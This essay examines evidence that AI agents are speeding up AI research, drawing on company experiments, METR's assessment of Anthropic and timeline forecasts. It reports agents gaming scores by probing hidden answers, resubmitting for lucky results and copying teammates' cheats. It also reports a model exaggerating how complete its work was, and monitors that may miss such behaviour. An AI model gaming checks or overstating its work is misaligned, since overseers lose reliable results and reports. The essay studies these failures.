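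In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that in 60 hours the agent tried over 50 sets of training data and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The agent was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did. It avoided the problem of scale by experimenting on the large model itself. This was practical because the winning dataset had only about 2,400 examples, but nobody could test 50 pre-training recipes on a frontier model that way.

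Written records seemed to help. On one fault, the agents closed 23.3 percent of the gap with the shared forum and 17.1 percent without it. In a separate comparison, they closed 29.4 percent with a survey of earlier research that other agents had written for them and 20.7 percent without it. Each condition had only one run, so either difference could be due to chance.

The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, and people's main contribution was the benchmarks.

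### When agents game the score

An agent that searches hard for a high score will find flaws in the scoring as well as good ideas. In the first Anthropic experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Others worked out hidden answers by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score rose. The researchers had tried to make the tests hard to exploit, but they didn't predict these tricks. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extreme, such as ten over hundreds of hours.

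Cheating rates vary widely between models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists further results from the same test, including 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

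Even a low cheating rate can be a problem when a company keeps only the best results. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts, 3 percent of the honest ones produce an improvement, and every cheat gets a winning score. At a cheating rate of 0.8 percent, there are 8 false winners and about 30 real ones, so about a fifth of the winners are false. At 4.1 percent, about 59 percent are false. The actual share depends on how tempting it is to cheat on the task and how many cheats succeed, and a monitor can remove many of the false winners.

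Chen and colleagues used several such checks. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper. One monitor checked the code for banned data, and another checked that the code matched the paper. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. Anthropic cautions that its monitor worked partly because the agents' reasoning still tended to reveal what they were doing.

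Shared records help agents build on one another's work, but they can also spread cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the shared record was empty and agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent did. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. A company that wants agents to learn from failures may therefore have to delete cheats from the record, even though a complete record would be more useful to the people checking it.

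### The cost of checking

Rearranging research this way moves people's work from running experiments to checking them. At 15 minutes each, reading all 1,601 short papers would take about 400 hours. Reading only the top three for each of the ten faults would take less than eight, but then the company has to trust automatic monitors to check the rest. In the follow-up, the monitors that approved the code used the same model as the agents and could have missed the same problems.

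Human checking is also expensive relative to the agents' work. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour and spent about $4 an hour on an agent's language model use, so an hour of human inspection costs as much as about 37 hours of agent time, excluding the cost of chips. Wen and colleagues found that understanding the agents' solutions took them far less time than inventing solutions would have. They expect the solutions to become harder to understand if agents optimize only for scores and their ideas become less familiar.

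Someone also has to design the tests, and Wen and colleagues conclude that this is becoming the bottleneck in alignment research, more than proposing and trying ideas. Agents may be slow to take it over, since METR found models weak at some open-ended tasks, including designing evaluations.

### Ideas without a cheap test

Some research can't be rearranged because nobody knows of a quick measurement that predicts the result. In the first Anthropic experiment, directions that relied on reinforcement learning mostly failed because the small models weren't capable enough, though the same directions might have worked in larger ones. A new or rare fault may have no benchmark, and other faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

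In the follow-up, five agents made an average of 160 attempts per fault in at most two days. If each attempt took five days to test instead of half an hour, the same agents would need 160 days. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which experiments will work, so that agents run only the most promising. That would bring back the need for research judgment, although the model could at least learn from thousands of recorded results.

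Production work also has requirements that are hard to put in a single score. Wen and colleagues mention efficient use of the chips and compatibility with existing software. A company could add a test for each requirement, but it has to know about the requirement first.

### People and agents together

Paleka argued in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* that agents bring results sooner even if they only assist people, so a company can benefit from rearranging research long before agents can do all of it. An agent would be more useful, for example, if it learned what a particular researcher usually means by a vague instruction, and a company could train this skill using records of their work together.

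Suppose a project needs ten experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. For each experiment, a researcher spends half a day deciding what to try and three days writing and debugging code, and the training run takes one day. The project takes 45 working days. If agents cut the coding to half a day, the project takes 20 days, even though the researcher still makes every decision. But if each training run takes ten days, the same cut in coding time shortens the project only from 135 days to 110. A faster proxy for the training run would then save more time than a better coding agent, provided that its results still led the researcher to the same decisions.

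## What measurements inside AI companies show

Only the companies can measure how much agents shorten real research projects, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to publish figures. If the research splits into benchmark-sized tasks, a company's models should improve faster and faster as agents succeed at more of those tasks. Otherwise, agents should keep succeeding at more tasks while overall progress approaches a limit set by the work they can't do.

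A moderate speedup, such as a doubling, fits either view. If benchmark-sized tasks make up half of a company's research and nothing else gets faster, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 2, even with perfect agents. If such tasks make up 95 percent of the work, the limit is 20. Continued acceleration after a doubling would therefore be strong evidence against the skeptics' view.

A speedup may also have causes other than AI, because companies have been hiring people and buying chips at the same time. METR points out that estimating AI's share of the progress requires separate estimates of what human research and training compute contributed. Measures of progress also lag, because a gain appears in them only once a model incorporates it.

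### OpenAI's agents on real research tasks

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. The company counts every eight hours of agent running time as a workday. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the researchers'. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by November the heaviest users had reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

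These figures measure how much researchers use agents rather than how much useful work the agents produce. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails still counts as a full workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much running time produces 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute supply had grown a lot too.

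A less formal observation bears more directly on whether research splits into tasks. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Agents now appear to do much of this troubleshooting, even though fixing a company's internal software seems to depend on knowing its history.

In November, OpenAI published an even more useful measure, its estimates of how often agents complete researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these success rates by how long the tasks would take a person.

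| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

With a constant hazard rate, agents would have succeeded on about 21 percent (0.46²) of the longer tasks in October, but they succeeded on 35 percent. Either agents recover from some of their mistakes, or researchers are choosier about which long tasks they delegate.

These rates are surprisingly low next to METR's results. On METR's curve with b equal to 1, they correspond to a time horizon of roughly two and a half to three hours, compared with up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer tasks. Part of the gap may arise because OpenAI doesn't count a task as an unaided success if a researcher stepped in, even if the agent would have finished it alone. The human times may explain even more of the gap, because METR's horizons use the times of newcomers, who took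 many times as long as maintainers on tasks in METR's own codebase. If OpenAI's time estimates assume someone who knows the company's code, that familiarity could account for the whole difference.

Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks when monitoring training runs but only 25 percent when writing code to serve models to users. They may have struggled with serving code because it has to fit a large existing system and particular chips, which makes it a form of integration. The serving tasks may also have been longer or harder in other ways. A lack of automatic scores probably isn't the main problem, because the speed and correctness of serving code are fairly easy to test.

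OpenAI believes it has built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still provide substantial direction. In the six months before the September report, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. That count treats a one-line correction the same as rescuing a failing task, so it doesn't measure how much work people saved. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

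### How researchers choose what to delegate

A success rate on delegated tasks depends on which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose a team has 100 tasks, and agents would succeed at 70 percent of the 40 tidy ones and 10 percent of the 60 messy ones. If researchers delegate only the tidy tasks, the company will measure a success rate of 70 percent, although agents would succeed at only 34 percent of all 100.

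The bias can also hide progress. If better agents succeed at 80 percent of the tidy tasks and 20 percent of the messy ones, researchers may start to delegate everything. The measured success rate would then fall from 70 percent to 44, even though the agents had improved at both kinds of task. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, so the rise from 23 to 46 percent may understate how much its agents improved. Even so, 46 percent may overstate how much of the research they could do.

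OpenAI's method adds another bias. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the September analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It was therefore less likely to count work with ambiguous results, where skeptics expect agents to have the most trouble. A fairer test would give agents a random sample of researchers' tasks, including some that researchers would rather do themselves, and have experienced colleagues judge the results.

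### Anthropic's estimates of its own speedup

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which can rate far more work than people could read but may share the blind spots of the model they are rating. Anthropic's staff had found that Claude Mythos 5.1 often exaggerated how complete its work was, so a rater that relied on an agent's own account could overstate what the agent did. A modest, constant bias could not explain such a steep rise, but the 26 percent figure itself is less certain.

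The share of work Claude leads doesn't by itself determine how much research speeds up. If Claude took over 26 percent of the work and did it instantly, and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The speedup would be larger if Claude also helped with the work that people led, and smaller if people spent much of the saved time supervising.

Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that its best-known output figure, eight times as much code per engineer per day, is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

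In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this conclusion because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning they no longer registered improvements in its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the risk report was less definite. It gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under 2 times, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

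The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI plausibly caused the increase. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

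### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing the data.

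METR's staff also saw measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to the unreleased models.

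METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR fitted separate trends to the periods before and since October 2025 and compared their slopes.

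| Analysis | Recent rate relative to earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

Mowshowitz explains that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models, which the public can't use, raised it to about 1.9. With public models alone, someone could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace, but that explanation is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

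METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so the competitors' scores would be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. These reasons have different implications for the 1.9, and there isn't enough public data to tell which is right.

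### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but says this is substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. Progress would then have been about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it (2 ÷ 1.2).

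METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research, though it withheld the details. A burst of good human ideas could have started the acceleration even if AI now sustains it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR gave no decisive evidence that AI was the cause.

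This is partly because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that might help competitors speed up their own work. METR could share its main conclusions and describe the redacted material in general terms. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

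The redactions matter most for bottlenecks, because Anthropic removed the analysis of them and outsiders can't tell how closely METR examined each one. METR found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, and no strong diminishing returns. If that is right, integration, large training runs and research judgment have not yet imposed a hard limit on Anthropic's progress. But a limit can be hard to see before a company reaches it. In the example where half the work can't be sped up, research would still be accelerating when it reached 1.5 times its old pace.

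The redacted evidence is worth taking seriously partly because it led METR to conclude that there had been a substantial acceleration, which Mowshowitz reports its team had not foreseen. He also reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because people inside AI companies had been saying much the same for months.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

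If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have raised the output of researchers' labor by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that increase at roughly tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The argument starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the compute multipliers that researchers have found, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose more compute and better methods each used to supply half of progress, or 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If total progress doubles while compute grows at the same rate as before, better methods must supply 1.5 of the 2, three times as much as before. If methods used to supply two thirds of progress, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup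 and AI's share of it.

Finding better methods takes both labor and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of finding better methods = L^0.5 × E^0.5

where L is research labor and E is experiment compute. If E grows no faster than before, doubling or tripling the rate takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts it at perhaps 10, while stressing that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

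A tenfold speedup means doing everything ten times faster, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because a larger team has to coordinate more.

The result depends heavily on squaring an uncertain number. If methods and compute contribute equally to progress, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace implies that methods are improving 1.6 to 5 times as fast. Squaring those figures gives an uplift of 2.6 to 25, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026 is close to the bottom of that range.

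The assumption that labor and compute matter equally is just as important. The table shows the uplift for other weights, where the weight is the exponent on L.

| Speedup in finding better methods | Weight 0.7 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 2 times | 2.7 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 3 times | 4.8 | 9.0 | 39 |

The labor uplift also depends heavily on AI's share of the acceleration. If AI caused only 80 percent of it, methods would have supplied 0.7 without AI's help instead of 0.5. AI would then have made them improve about 2.1 times as fast (1.5 ÷ 0.7), which requires a labor uplift of 4.6, about half of the 9 that Cotra's upper figure gives.

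Cotra's formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so more labor can always make up for scarce compute. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the speedup is

1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/E)

If E stays at 1, this can never exceed 2, even with unlimited labor. A threefold speedup in finding methods would then require experiment compute to grow faster than before or each experiment to become more informative. AI could have made experiments more informative, for instance by catching faulty runs early, which works like extra compute. So METR's central estimate, if correct, is some evidence against a tight compute bottleneck, but it doesn't show that all of the gain came from labor.

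The argument also assumes that each point on Anthropic's index represents the same proportional gain in effective compute. If points represented smaller gains at higher scores, the index could rise twice as fast without effective compute growing twice as fast.

Cotra notes that the estimate agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Earlier METR research had also shown that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

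A tenfold uplift would also be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's automation estimate if researchers still needed about the same mix of work as before. Suppose a project that used to take 100 hours of labor now takes 10. Even if Claude did 26 of the original hours without any human time, people would have to do the other 74 hours of work in 10, more than seven times as fast. Both figures could be right if researchers changed the mix, for example by running more experiments and spending less time choosing among them. But an uplift of 3 to 5 fits the published evidence more easily than one of 10.

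Even a fourfold uplift would be a problem for the strictest version of the skeptical view. If research needed its tasks in fixed proportions, AI would have to remove at least three quarters of the labor to produce that uplift. Either benchmark-sized tasks would then make up most of the work, or agents would be helping with much of the rest.

### Progress on an index made of benchmarks

AECI is based on models' benchmark scores, so it can't show whether skill at benchmarks carries over to research. But it is some evidence about how Anthropic produces those models. To raise the index, the company has to choose methods, combine them and complete large training runs, however the models are tested. If integration had kept the whole process from speeding up, the index should not have risen twice as fast.

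But the same rise could come from narrower progress. For example, agents could write thousands of automatically scored practice tasks, which Anthropic could use for reinforcement learning. The next model would do better on similar benchmarks, and the index would rise quickly. That model could then write even more practice tasks, yet be no better than its predecessor at choosing a research project or noticing that a training run that looks smooth is going wrong. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and Lorica says it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

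OpenAI's success rates come from tasks that researchers wanted done, not from a benchmark, so they partly test whether improvement carries over to everyday research. The rate at which agents completed two-to-four-hour tasks unaided doubled between March and October, so at least some of the improvement did carry over. But people had already chosen these tasks and marked them out for an agent, so the transfer to planning and choosing projects remains largely unmeasured.

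## How forecasts of automated AI research depend on the answer

Nobody has measured how well agents plan and choose research projects, so forecasters have to make assumptions about it. They forecast the date when AI can do all of the research and the speed of AI progress before and after that date.

If research is a chain of benchmark-sized tasks, AI research will be automated roughly when agents can reliably do the longest ones. Otherwise, forecasters have to add time for agents to learn to integrate their work, operate at full scale and exercise research judgment. The answer also affects how fast research moves before then, because the work agents can't do limits how much they can speed up research as a whole. Once AI can do all the work, forecasts no longer depend on how well the labor divides, but they still depend on whether small experiments can replace large ones, because automated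 researchers would also need chips to test their ideas.

### The gaps in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. For its timeline, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". This is defined as an AI system that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer, and the company must be able to run 30 copies of it for every research engineer using 5 percent of its compute. The definition includes writing the code for experiments but not choosing which experiments to run.

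One of their two methods started from RE-Bench, METR's set of stand-alone research engineering problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far and projected that agents would match the best people in 2026. They expected agents at that level to still need a lot of supervision on real eight-hour tasks. They then listed the gaps between such an agent and a superhuman coder, and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. The table shows their median estimates and those of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

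| Gap | What the agent must also do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without supplied tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that connect | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
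| Specialization | Work on a frontier company's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Be much cheaper and 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | | 43 | 33 | 75 |

Engineering complexity, feedback loops, parallel projects and specialization cover much of what benchmark-sized tasks leave out. Together they account for about 12 months in Lifland's estimates, 8 in Jurkovic's and 34 in FutureSearch's. They make up two thirds of the difference between Lifland's total and FutureSearch's, so these forecasters disagreed mainly about how far real projects differ from tidy tasks, and much less about how quickly agents would learn to do longer tasks.

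The estimates for these four gaps are also among the least certain. Lifland's 80 percent interval for the feedback gap runs from 0.8 to 45 months. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated a very small gap for parallel projects because they thought an agent able to handle month-long tasks and huge codebases would already have most of the skill needed. Someone who considers integration a separate difficulty would reject that reasoning, and the forecast includes no data that could settle the disagreement.

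In the model, AI speeds up research as agents cross the gaps, which shortens these totals. Lifland's median date from this method was 2028, revised to 2030 after corrections in May 2025. FutureSearch's median was 2032.

### Gaps that nobody listed

*Comments on AI 2027* discusses the criticism that people are bad at predicting which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once agents have crossed the listed ones. It replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what superhuman coding requires, but accepts that the history is a reason for caution, since people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master chess.

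Lifland allowed 5.5 months for unlisted gaps, about 13 percent of the total. That seems low if the criticism is right. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, an essay by the FutureSearch forecasters, accepts the estimate of when agents would saturate RE-Bench but argues that those agents might still be very far from superhuman coders in production.

Claude models have since beaten people on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks without coming close to replacing its researchers, which supports the claim that there is a gap but doesn't show how long it will take to cross. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. A scenario could be roughly right about those quantities and still be wrong about work that nobody measures.

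### From gaps to measured speedups

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since replaced the list of gaps. Its newer model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At first, the group estimated the date from the time horizon such a system would need. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he reduced the required horizon from three years to one.

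Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". They don't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second doubt is the question of whether research splits into tasks. If an agent could do checkable tasks of any length but still couldn't join a project halfway through, no horizon would be long enough.

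Their preferred method now uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If the uplift in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered something like a lower bound, it would arrive in about April 2030.

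Uplift is a better guide than the time horizon because engineers gain little from an agent whose work doesn't fit into their project. But extrapolating uplift still assumes that no important task resists automation near the end. If coding needs its tasks in fixed proportions, an uplift of 20 is possible only when people do less than 5 percent of the original work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* treats the possibility that some work will always need people as unrealistic, and the full model rules it out. The update does allow for missing steps in other ways. The model now includes the time needed to retrain an AI with each new method, and Halstead gave a 25 percent chance that unknown sequential bottlenecks would stretch the period after an automated coder arrives to at least six months.

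METR's assessment of Anthropic led the group to change its forecasts again in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. All of the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Such a system would have research judgment, and a company would choose it over the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

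Three simple extrapolations support these dates. One continues the recent trend in AI's research judgment and gives July or September 2027. Another uses Anthropic's figures for how many research tasks Claude has automated to each level and gives late 2027. The third extends staff members' own estimates of their uplift and gives mid-2028. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because all three methods assume that recent trends will continue through the remaining work. If the tasks that people still do are the ones that are hard to automate, all of the dates are too early.

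### A month or a year

A simple calculation shows how much the required time horizon matters. Suppose AI can take over research once it can do checkable tasks that take a person one month (167 working hours), or alternatively one year (2,000 hours). Public models had reached about 27 hours in November 2026, and METR's doubling time was 3.6 months. The number of months until the horizon reaches t hours is

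3.6 × log₂(t / 27)

This is 9.5 months for the shorter requirement and 22.4 for the longer one. The table also shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success, doubling every 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 80% success, using METR's curve with b = 1 | April 2028 | May 2029 |
| Work measured in the time of an expert who is 18 times as fast | December 2028 | January 2030 |
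| Doubling every 7 months, as in 2019–2025 | June 2028 | July 2030 |

At the current pace, requiring a time horizon twelve times as long delays the forecast date by only about 13 months. In 2025, Lifland's 80 percent interval for the required horizon on METR's tasks ran from one month to 1,200 years. If the trend continued, agents would reach even 1,200 years, with 80 percent success, in mid-2032. Anyone who expects a much later date therefore has to reject either the assumption that some finite horizon is enough or the assumption that the trend will hold.

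The calculation also depends on which tasks define the horizon. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50 percent horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90 percent reliability, it predicted a horizon of only hours or days. By the 50 percent measure, agents would already meet the one-year requirement, although they haven't taken over research.

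In an explanation of the group's disagreements, the AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's reason for thinking a finite horizon could be enough. Agents would only have to reach "escape velocity", improving so quickly that their horizon always stayed ahead of the tasks they needed to do next. For example, agents that can do one-month tasks might produce better agents within a month, before anyone needs a one-year task done. But this works only if one-month tasks are enough to produce the better agents, which is the point in dispute.

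### Labor and experiment compute

If AI takes over all the research labor, progress might keep accelerating without new chips, because better algorithms would let a company run more or better AI researchers, which would find still better algorithms. Eth and Davidson analyzed this possibility, called a software intelligence explosion, for Forethought in 2025 and considered it plausible. The outcome depends on whether each round of improvement adds more than enough research ability to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

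Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the loop as

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms, K is experiment compute, L is labor, F combines K and L into research effort, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms improve. λ is at most 1 and allows for each researcher getting less done when more of them work at once.

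When AI does the labor, L grows in proportion to A while K stays fixed. Whether progress explodes then depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. The last column of the table uses illustrative values of 0.4 for φ and 0.8 for λ.

| Labor and compute | Condition for an explosion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute easily (σ above 1) | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, so yes |
| σ = 1, with equal weights | φ + 0.5λ > 1 | 0.8, so no |
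| Don't substitute easily (σ below 1) | φ > 1 | 0.4, so no |

With the same values, doubling research effort eventually yields λ/(1 − φ), or about 1.33, doublings of efficiency. Each round would then be larger than the last, but only if extra labor can keep making up for the fixed supply of chips. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could also have produced one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

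### Two estimates from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper over that period, while researchers' pay rose. If a company can easily replace labor with compute, it should respond by buying much more compute per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that when wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises about sixfold. On this estimate, limited compute wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

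They then replaced raw compute with a count of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. Chips had become cheaper, but frontier models had grown so much that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labor and frontier experiments are needed in fixed proportions, and extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

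The value of σ makes a large difference even for a limited increase in labor. With equal weights and no extra compute, ten times as much labor raises research effort about 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58, about 3.2-fold if σ is 1, and not at all if σ is zero.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed a ratio of one to three for every company in every year. The exact ratio doesn't affect σ, but a change in it over time would. In the second model, the assumption also fixes the number of frontier experiments, so they warn that this model's estimate "could be badly wrong." Calculating compute prices another way lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill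 and Wu helped write, calls their findings inconclusive.

Which version is right depends largely on how well small experiments predict large runs. If a team can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant advantage like this wouldn't change σ, but if automated researchers became better than people at predicting from small models, the effect would be like getting more compute. Scaling laws predict loss well but miss faults such as Moonshot's growing logits, which suggests that the answer differs between kinds of research.

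### Spurts and self-sustaining growth

Until AI can do all the labor, the work left to people also matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research tasks as hard to substitute for one another. In the model, better technology lets the same chips do more AI research and reduces the share of tasks that need people. More AI research alone can't remove the human bottleneck, so that share has to keep falling. The model leaves out the compute used for experiments.

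*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how AI that helps with only some parts of training could cause a "growth spurt". The spurt ends once the other parts use most of the compute, as in Amdahl's law, or once the improved parts reach a ceiling. For example, software that uses chips at 50 percent of their capacity can at most double in speed. According to the paper, AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, so a company could speed up rapidly and then stall at work that is harder to judge.

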